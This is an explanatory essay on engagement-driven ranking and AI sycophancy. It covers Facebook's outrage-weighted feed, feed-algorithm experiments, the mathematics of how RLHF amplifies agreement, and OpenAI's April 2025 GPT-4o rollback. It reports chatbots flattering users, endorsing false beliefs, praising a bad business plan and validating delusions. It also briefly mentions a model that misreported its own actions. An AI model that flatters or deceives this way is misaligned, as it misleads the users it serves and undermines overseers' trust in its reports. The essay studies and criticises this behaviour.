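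*How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked documents, reports that Facebook gave a like 1 point, a reshare 5 and a written comment 15 to 30. Ten furious comments could therefore add as many points to a post as 150 to 300 likes. Merril and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, report that, starting in 2017, each emoji reaction, such as "love", "haha" or "angry", counted as five likes.

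Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes an extra step and so suggests a stronger impression, according to Nieman Lab (2021). Zuckerberg has acknowledged that people can use reactions to express dislike. Yet the system gave all five emoji equal weight whatever the person meant by them, according to a news report carried by Canal Meio.

One Facebook employee warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, according to Machine Learning Times' *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'*. An outside report from the same year, described by Nieman Lab, found that Facebook's 2018 change to its feed had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns.

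Political Wire's *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (2021) quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of Facebook's internal research, which found that publishers and political parties were reorienting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism because these drew comments and reactions. Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'* reports that parties in the European Union, Taiwan and India told Facebook that the change to its News Feed formula had forced them to "skew negative". Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, said that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content".

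A party that campaigns negatively has a reason to blame an algorithm, and Facebook had no comparison group of parties unaffected by the change. Company spokesperson Drew Pusateri said Facebook had tested several versions and done significant research before the launch. Even so, Facebook's staff concluded that the change was making the platform angrier, the opposite of its announced purpose, so the case meets the part of the definition about the developer's stated aims.

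Facebook was slow to give up the new formula. Newser reports that Zuckerberg resisted some proposed fixes because he worried that they would reduce engagement. But by September 2020, emoji reactions were worth only 0 to 2 points. When Facebook eventually cut the angry reaction's value to zero, engagement did not change, according to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a note on the *Washington Post*'s reporting.

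### Switching the algorithm off, and switching it on

The main evidence against strong effects comes from research on the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to replace the algorithmic feeds of consenting users with chronological ones. These users then spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil language and more content from moderate friends, but on both platforms they also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources.

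Over three months, none of this detectably changed their political knowledge, their positions on issues or their dislike of the opposing side. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* notes that related experiments with Meta, which reduced reshared posts or content from like-minded sources, did not change political attitudes either. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that public debate overstates how far algorithms are to blame for people's exposure to problematic content and how far social media is to blame for polarisation.

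A known flaw in the Facebook comparison is that the company temporarily changed its algorithm after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* shows that these emergency measures reduced misinformation in the algorithmic feed, which the Facebook study used as its control. The chronological feed therefore looked worse than it would have in ordinary times. This affects the finding about untrustworthy sources more than the one about attitudes.

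A later experiment on X tested the effects of switching the algorithmic feed on and of switching it off. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one. The study compared each group that switched with similar users who kept their original feed. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

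| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other side | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first four effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off are. For example, 25% of the people who switched it on called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. A small sample can't explain the lack of significant effects in the right-hand column, because the switching-off comparison involved about 3,760 people and the switching-on comparison only about 1,200.

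Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason in the accounts that people followed. X's algorithm cut the share of posts from news organisations from 27% to 11% and showed more posts from political activists. People who switched it on began to follow conservative activists, so even their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never left the chronological setting. Someone who later switches the algorithm off still follows the same accounts and therefore still reads much the same opinions.

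People who had chosen the chronological feed themselves may also react differently to new content. They were older and better educated. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues could not adjust for personality. The direction of the political shift may be particular to X in 2023. A change of opinion also does not show that users reject the feed. The experiment found no significant effect on their wellbeing, and the algorithm increased their use of X.

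### How both sets of findings can hold

The Meta experiment took people off algorithms they were already using, so it corresponds to the right-hand column of the table, where turning off X's algorithm also had no detectable effect on attitudes. The Meta experiment couldn't measure how the algorithms affected people when they first encountered them. By the time it began, Facebook and Instagram users may already have followed the accounts and formed the opinions that the ranking encouraged.

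The studies also measured different things. The Twitter audit asked people how they felt about their political opponents right after reading a tweet, while Guess and colleagues measured general attitudes over three months. Posts can repeatedly irritate someone without changing what they think of the other side. On X, too, the algorithm didn't change how much people disliked the other side. The null results are therefore evidence against the claim that feeds have made people more polarised, but they don't undermine the findings that engagement-based ranking selects angrier posts and that users are less keen on the political posts it picks than on those in a chronological feed.

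Experiments that change the feeds of a few thousand people cannot measure the effect of changing everyone's feed. A participant who moved to a chronological feed in 2020 still read posts by publishers, politicians and friends who had spent years learning what Facebook's algorithm promoted. If Facebook had switched the algorithm off for everybody, those authors would have had less reason to write angry posts, and the chronological feed might have become calmer. The complaints from parties and publishers after 2018 suggest that this effect could be substantial.

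## How approval ratings teach a chatbot to agree

Feed makers mostly have to guess from behaviour what people like, whereas chatbot makers can ask people to judge an answer. Judging takes more thought than clicking, but it is also biased, because people tend to rate an answer somewhat higher if it agrees with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how this small preference can grow into a strong habit in the chatbot. RLHF, short for reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a chatbot against a reward model.

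### What raters reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the bias in data that Anthropic had used to train its assistants. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful one, and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being picked, all else being equal.

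Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance. The statistical model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it was not trained on, using these features alone. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%, so the features seem to capture most of what a reward model could learn from these choices.

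Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 common misconceptions and paired a persuasive endorsement of each with a correction that explained the mistake. Crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the endorsement higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. When the correction came without an explanation, it scored the endorsement higher 95% of the time. The endorsements were unusually polished, since each was the best of 4,096 attempts.

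But agreement is often the right response, so a preference for it is not necessarily a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separated valid claims from invalid ones. It measured the share of pairs in which the more agreeable answer was preferred, minus the share in which the less agreeable one was. Sharma and colleagues had analysed the HH-RLHF dataset.

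| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Recruited annotators in five countries | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

In the HH-RLHF data, much of the preference for agreement seems to come from cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model may still learn from such data to score agreement highly in general. In Chatbot Arena, voters favoured agreement most strongly when users made invalid moral claims. Whether raters reward agreement with a mistake therefore depends a good deal on who they are and what they are rating.

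### From choices to scores

Shapira and colleagues consider questions in which the user reveals a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. The formula that links score gaps to raters' choices, 1/(1 + e^−d), also works in reverse. If raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one with probability P, the gap between them is

d = ln(P / (1 − P))

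If raters choose agreement 56% of the time, the gap is 0.24, and at 62% it is about 0.5.

Averaging d over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer measures the raters' bias. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if the choices fit the formula and the reward model has unlimited data, agreeing answers score higher on average exactly when this measure is positive. The bias need not favour either side of a debate. If raters reward agreement both with people who want higher taxes and with people who want lower ones, the reward model can learn to reward both kinds of agreement, so a politically balanced dataset would not remove the problem.

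Agreement can also win most comparisons and still get the lower average score. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so fawning that they lose 99% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons. But the score gaps are +0.41 for the ordinary agreeing answers and −4.6 for the fawning ones, which average about −0.09, so the reward model would slightly favour correction.

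### How optimisation multiplies the gap

Shapira and colleagues write optimisation pressure as β. If reinforcement learning strikes the best possible balance between high scores and closeness to the base policy, the result has an exact form:

new probability of an answer = base probability × e^(β × score) / Z

Z is the average of e^(β × score) over the base policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. This kind of training therefore reweights answers the chatbot could already give. Because the weight is exponential, the same difference in score produces a larger ratio of probabilities as β grows.

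Suppose the base policy agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and each agreeing answer scores 0.5 while each correction scores 0. At a pressure of 2, an agreeing answer has a weight of e^(2 × 0.5) = 2.72 and a correction has a weight of 1. Multiplying by the original shares gives 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 for agreement and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for correction, so agreement rises to 0.82/1.52, or about 54%. At a pressure of 4, the weight of an agreeing answer is 7.39 and agreement reaches about 76%, even though the raters whose preferences produced the 0.5 score gap chose agreement in only 62% of comparisons.

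Shapira and colleagues' first theorem gives the change for any distribution of scores:

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(agreement, e^(β × score)) / Z

Cov is the covariance across the base policy's answers, and it is positive if agreeing answers tend to have larger weights. If every answer either agrees with the user or corrects them, Cov equals the share that agree, times the share that correct, times the difference in average weight (agreeing minus correcting). In the example at pressure 2, that is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.72 = 0.36. Dividing by Z, which is 1.52, gives a rise of 24 percentage points in the share that agree, from 30% to 54%.

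The product of the two shares is close to zero if the chatbot almost always gives the same kind of answer, so a model that is sure of its facts hardly changes. The table keeps the gap at 0.5 and varies how often the base policy agrees.

| Agreement before optimisation | Pressure 2 | Pressure 4 | Pressure 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 76% | 96% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 36% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 5.2% |

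Confidence gives less protection as pressure rises, because a given pressure multiplies the odds of agreement by the same factor in every row. At a pressure of 8 the factor is about 55, which raises a 1% chance of agreement to about 36%.

### Average scores and rare high scores

Under weak pressure, the change in agreement is roughly β times the covariance between agreement and the score itself, so agreement rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones, and falls if they score lower. Under strong pressure, a few answers with exceptionally high scores can matter more than the averages.

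Suppose agreeing answers always score 1, 95% of corrections score 0, and the remaining 5% are excellent and score 3. Corrections then average 0.15. From a base rate of 30%, agreement rises to 37% at a pressure of 1. But at a pressure of 2 it falls to 13%, because each excellent correction now has a weight of about 403, against 7.4 for an agreeing answer. The reverse can also happen, if a few agreeing answers score so highly that they outweigh a better average for corrections. A developer who has checked only the average scores could therefore wrongly predict whether agreement will rise or fall.

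### Keeping the best of several answers

A company can also use a reward model without retraining the chatbot. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot drafts N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. A larger N means more optimisation pressure.

Choosing the highest-scoring of N drafts also reweights the base policy, but by an answer's rank, not its exact score. If an answer scores at least as high as a fraction U of the answers that the chatbot might give, selection multiplies its probability by N × U^(N−1). With four drafts, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes 2.9 times as likely, and one at the median becomes half as likely. Selection therefore increases agreement if agreeing answers are over-represented near the top of the ranking. In the extreme case where every agreeing answer outscores every correction, the user sees an agreeing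 answer whenever at least one draft agrees. A chatbot that agrees 30% of the time without selection would then agree 76% of the time with four drafts and 94% with eight.

Selecting among answers can also reduce sycophancy if the reward model scores corrections higher. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were less likely to give in to users' mistaken beliefs or repeat their mistakes. They were still more sycophantic than answers chosen by the same reward model after a prompt asking for truthfulness. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work more when the user said they liked it.

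### How often reward models favour agreement

To see how common a positive gap is, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions with some added pressure from a simulated user. In one version, the user suggests a wrong answer but admits to being unsure. For example, the user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and guesses that it does. In the other, the user replies to the chatbot's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

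For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human choices, then scored them. The supportive answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer. On the rest, the accurate answers scored higher, so optimising for these scores should make a chatbot less sycophantic on those prompts.

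Shapira and colleagues tested this prediction on a different chatbot. They divided the prompts by whether the answer that agreed with the user's mistake had scored higher, then applied best-of-N selection with the same reward model. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had scored higher and less common on the others. The chatbot was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it. The best-of-N result follows partly from the method, because they used the same reward model to divide the prompts and to pick the answers. But it shows that a score gap measured on staged answers can predict how selection changes the answers another model writes naturally.

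The figure of 30 to 40% is less certain. The instruction to support the user probably also made answers warmer, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or strength of sentiment, so some of the measured gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging style. Their reward models were also small (0.4 to 7 billion parameters), although the figure hardly varied with size. Size seems to matter more in *One Bias After Another* (2026), which reports how often reward models that had favoured the right answer switched to a wrong one the user suggested. Across four sets of questions, a 0.6-billion-parameter model switched in 34 to 60% of cases, and an 8-billion-parameter model from the same series in 20 to 37%.

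### When users rate their own conversations

Shapira and colleagues offer two reasons why raters might favour answers that agree with a user's false belief. Agreement can seem kinder, even to a rater who knows the user is wrong. Or the rater may share the false belief and prefer the answer that looks correct.

If the second reason is important, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer. Someone who thinks muscle turns into fat will tend to mark down a correction, while an independent rater may well know that the correction is right. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on users' ratings of their own conversations produces more sycophantic chatbots than training on independent ratings. Their conjecture would apply to thumbs-up data like the data OpenAI used for GPT-4o.

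Nobody has tested the conjecture directly. A proper test would have the users who wrote the questions and a separate group rate the same answers, then train a reward model on each set of ratings. In the table of three datasets, Chatbot Arena's voters, who judge answers to their own questions, showed the strongest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. This hints that the conjecture is right, but the datasets also differ in their topics, instructions and the models that wrote the answers. Independent raters would not remove the bias completely. The crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' misconception test had not stated the false beliefs themselves, but they still sometimes preferred answers that endorsed them.

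### What the theory simplifies

Shapira and colleagues assume a reward model with unlimited data and a training process that finds the ideal policy exactly. Real reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons, and if raters' choices do not fit the scoring formula, agreement can get the lower average score even when the measure of bias is positive. The bias guarantees agreement a higher average score only if it is larger than the reward model's average error. They also derive a penalty on agreement that would cancel the drift, but it depends on the same assumptions.

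The theory also treats every question separately, but real training adjusts one set of internal numbers that the chatbot uses for all questions. A chatbot that learns to agree on questions it is unsure about may therefore also agree more on questions it can answer confidently. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, where they challenged 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. When the user named a different answer, most of the fully trained models gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones.

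Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from an AI judge whose instructions stressed either a value, such as supportiveness, or its opposite. Across 20 values, the model agreed inappropriately more often when the instructions stressed the value. The average difference grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 3 points after 1,000. The researchers had picked values whose instructions were likely to reward agreement, and with randomly chosen values the differences went both ways. The experiment therefore supports the idea that the effect of rewarding agreement builds up over training, but it does not show how large that effect is in commercial training.

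Replacing human raters with an AI judge may not prevent sycophancy, although Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for using one. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model trained on the preferences of Gemma, a Google model that judged answers against Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the reward model still rewarded it.

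### How much of the habit comes from ratings

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that ratings get too much of the blame for sycophancy. They tested three families of open models on three measures of sycophancy after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

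This is compatible with the theory, in which earlier training sets the starting rate of agreement and optimisation can move it either way. But it counts against the common view that ratings are the main source of sycophancy, at least in these models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues note that ratings could still have contributed, because developers had other companies' chatbots write many of the example answers used in the earlier training, and those chatbots had already gone through preference training.

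The answer also depends on which behaviour researchers measure. Yao and colleagues found that models that had only learned to continue text already deferred to claims in the question. At that stage they mostly did not drop an answer when the user objected, but every model did so after further training.

In one case, preference training clearly made a model give in to users more, even though the training data did not reward agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo 3, an open model that learned directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This stage made the model abandon 32% of its correct answers when users pushed back, up from 12%. Yet the preferred answers agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When only one answer in a pair endorsed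 a false premise, it was nearly always the rejected one.

Blank and colleagues traced most of the rise to pairs in which a large model had written the preferred answer and a small model the rejected one. The large model gave in to pushback 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs produced a model that gave in 35% of the time, and swapping the preferred and rejected labels cut this to 0.6%. OLMo 3 had apparently picked up the large model's habit from answers that didn't show it, so a developer who checked the pairs for a preference for agreement would have found none.

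## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Companies seldom publish how they train and test their products, so researchers usually have to study approval training on small open models. The GPT-4o update is an exception, because it changed a product with 500 million weekly users and OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short account, appeared on 29 April 2025, and the much fuller *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* followed on 2 May.

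### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It expected users to notice little and published few details, though Altman posted on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". Staff watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they saw that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. According to Fortune, Altman announced on Tuesday afternoon that all free users had the older version again and paying users would follow.

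By then, users had posted many screenshots on Reddit and X. In one Reddit post, ChatGPT called a plan to sell "shit on a stick" genius and suggested putting $30,000 into it, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). Another user pretended to have paranoid delusions, and the model praised their clarity and self-trust. OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. This behaviour was riskier because many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI said it had seen much less of a year earlier.

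Screenshots can't show how often the model was sycophantic, since some users were trying to provoke it and people tend to post the most absurd replies. OpenAI called the model "noticeably more sycophantic" but gave no figures for its behaviour before and after the update.

OpenAI's first fix was to change the system prompt, which briefly made the old prompt look like the cause. The old prompt had told the model to "match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, quotes an OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, who said the original system message had unintended effects. OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" phrase had not caused the problem and that the new prompt was only a stopgap. It traced the fault to the model's training.

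### OpenAI's diagnosis

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several rewards, which score whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and popular with users. The weight of each reward affects how the model behaves. Engineers often test small changes to the training separately and then combine them in one model. The April update combined changes that were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

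Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the new reward based on it had probably increased the shift towards sycophancy.

An invented example shows how changes can pass separately and fail together. Suppose that flattering answers initially score 0.6 points below candid ones, and that each of three changes raises their relative score by 0.3. The base policy flatters 30% of the time, and the optimisation pressure is 8. The formula that Shapira and colleagues use for reinforcement learning then gives these results:

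| Changes included | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering score minus candid score | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Flattering answers after training | 0.4% | 4% | 30% | 83% |

An engineer who tested any one of these three changes alone would find that the model still rarely flattered users, but together they make flattery its usual response.

OpenAI called its diagnosis an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". Neither account describes retraining the model without the thumbs reward, which would have been the most direct test. OpenAI was even less sure about memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, points out that such features are very hard to test because testers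 need simulated users with realistic histories.

Lambert also suspects that the thumbs reward was too easy to exploit. Users rate a single answer rather than choosing between two, so someone who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up may never have seen a franker one that would have served them better.

OpenAI's two accounts leave it somewhat unclear how new this use of ratings was. The first treats thumbs data as a regular part of training, while the second describes the reward as an addition. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary named after OpenAI's post, Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the ratings this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years.

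The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that GPT-4o had learned from users' choices well before April, through a method that OpenAI staff called "local user preference optimization". A blogger, ziyunli, reproduces the report's passages about this method. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and engineers trained the model on which ones people preferred. Early versions that relied heavily on this method improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but users liked the model. Engineers therefore kept using these preferences in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. On this account, the April reward increased an existing dependence on user approval.

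### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI ran several kinds of checks on the model before release. Its offline evaluations, which use prepared test questions, covered areas including mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results were generally good, including on tests of behaviour. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022 and Sharma and colleagues had published several in 2023. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance and the mirroring of users, but had not yet made that work part of its release process.

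OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly tested for harm that a malicious user might do with the model. They also covered answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. A chatbot that encourages a well-meaning person's bad plan could pass most of these tests. OpenAI had some tests for deception and hallucination (made-up facts), but used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

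Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, however, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

Finally, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers, and their usage patterns. The users seemed to like the new version. But the test was a poor check on the new reward, because both relied on thumbs ratings. If training had taught the model to earn approval by flattering people, that would have helped it in the test too.

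A few testers had doubts about the model, but its scores were good, and OpenAI launched it because test users had responded well. A week later, OpenAI called this decision "the wrong call". Lambert estimates the review covered hundreds of signals, and thinks so many measurements can make researchers believe they have measured everything important. He says AI researchers are also used to trusting measurements over a gut feeling.

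### What reporters learned about the decision

For a *New York Times* investigation published in November 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some speaking with the company's approval and others anonymously. They report that engineers made many candidate versions of the update, picked a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and ran A/B tests on these. The version that stood out became known inside the company as HH. Choosing a version this way would have added to the optimisation pressure from training.

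A month later, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* on how OpenAI's use of feedback from users had affected ChatGPT's popularity (*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*). The table compares claims from the two investigations with OpenAI's public statements. The claim in the last row comes from Schechner and colleagues, and the others come from Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

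| Claim | Who made it | What OpenAI has said |
|---|---|---|
| Test users preferred HH's answers | Four employees | Confirmed that test users seemed to like the update |
| Test users were more likely to return daily | Four employees | Said that A/B tests cover usage patterns, but gave no result |
| The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off | A member of the team | Confirmed that some expert testers felt this |
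| That team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy | Three employees | Said that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Training on user feedback caused a "wow" rise in daily users | One person who worked on the model | Mentioned no such rise in its two accounts |

The claim about the Slack channel matters most for judging the decision. If the three employees are right, some staff had identified the problem before the launch, whereas OpenAI's account suggests only a vague unease. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside formal testing.

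Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the *Times* that OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. This was controversial inside the company at the time. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the rates at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025.

None of this proves that OpenAI meant the model to flatter users. Lambert says that a surprising number of respected people in AI believe the change was intentional and that OpenAI reversed it only because of the backlash. He thinks it was a training and evaluation error. The people he had talked to who train chatbots' behaviour at leading companies were not thinking about user retention and were more concerned with how models should handle sensitive topics. However, even if trainers don't aim for engagement, a company can favour it when managers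 choose among the finished versions partly by how often users return. The evidence fits this explanation better than a deliberate plan to flatter people, although the claim that return visits affected the choice comes from unnamed employees.

### The problem was older than the update

OpenAI described the restored model as more balanced, but it probably had a milder form of the same fault. Altman had complained about the flattery in "the last couple of" updates, which, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, included GG, the March version that OpenAI had just brought back. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

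There had been earlier warnings too. In March, Altman and other leaders received many puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person had. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, confirmed to the *Times* that these emails alerted the company to behaviour it had not seen before. That month, OpenAI and MIT also published a study that linked heavy use of ChatGPT to worse mental and social outcomes. Safety researchers wanted to prompt people in very long sessions to take a break. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough, and the company did not take up the idea of break prompts until months later.

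Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using it for mental health support, and about becoming emotionally attached to it, began to increase almost as soon as OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Their method for monitoring these public posts could have detected the rise by October 2024, six months before the April update. Reddit users are not typical of all users, and they post about what seems new or moving to them. The study suggests that the model's personality was already affecting how they used it in 2024, but it doesn't show that the model was flattering them, because emotional attachment is different from sycophancy.

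### What OpenAI promised

In its first account, OpenAI said that it would train and instruct the model more explicitly against sycophancy and give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. It also planned to let users choose among several default personalities. The second account concentrated on the release process. OpenAI promised to:

- add tests for sycophancy to the checks before release;
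- treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good;
- give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing;
- try some models first with users who volunteer to give direct feedback;
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and measure better how well models follow the Model Spec;
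- announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

OpenAI did not promise in either account to stop training on thumbs ratings. Schechner and colleagues reported that in December 2025, after a challenge from Google, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". He reportedly believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of this training and could now benefit from the engagement it brought. In October, Turley had told employees that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users. Four employees said that his message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

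There is some evidence that a model's behaviour can now stop its launch. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, reports that OpenAI scrapped the release in September 2026. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, writes that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which covered whether it kept to what it had permission to do and how it reported its own actions. OpenAI had poor test scores to act on in that case, but its April 2025 promise also covers the harder situation in which the scores look good, users are pleased and only a few testers object.

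### Whether users and OpenAI rejected the behaviour

OpenAI's own rules clearly prohibited the behaviour. The Model Spec of 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update, told the model to help users and "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". It also banned comforting lies. In one example, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them. OpenAI counts the reply that she surely will if the user is truly sorry as a violation.

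The evidence that the behaviour happened repeatedly is also good. Many people reported the same pattern within days, and OpenAI confirmed it from its own monitoring, though it did not publish how often it occurred.

It is harder to tell what users thought of the update, because the test users approved of the model and Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the people who complained as OpenAI's "most vocal users". Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, said after the rollback that some people had liked the outgoing, emoji-rich personality, especially for brainstorming and design. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought it back for paying customers.

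But the two groups knew different things. A test user who read that their business plan was brilliant had little reason to doubt it. Someone who had also seen the model praise "shit on a stick" knew that its praise was not evidence of a good idea. By the standard of informed reflection, the later complaints should therefore count for more than the test ratings. They are strong evidence that users reject praise for bad ideas, but weak evidence that they reject a warm and lively manner, which many apparently wanted to keep. OpenAI could have learned more by showing the test users what the model had told other people and then asking them to rate it again. Neither account mentions OpenAI doing this.

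The backlash also depended on how crude the flattery was. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, wrote that people were discussing sycophancy only because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". A subtler model could have won the same A/B test without giving users any screenshots worth sharing, and OpenAI had no release test that would have caught its sycophancy.

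## Companion chatbots tuned for longer conversations

OpenAI says it does not aim to hold ChatGPT users' attention. Companies that make companion chatbots sell conversation itself, for fun, friendship or romance, and some openly try to make it last. Most publish little about their training, but Meta is an exception. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta built 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The paper gives greater engagement as the goal. A character that keeps people talking therefore does what Meta wanted, and its habits count as unendorsed only where Meta itself regarded them as faults.

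### From live chats to a new version

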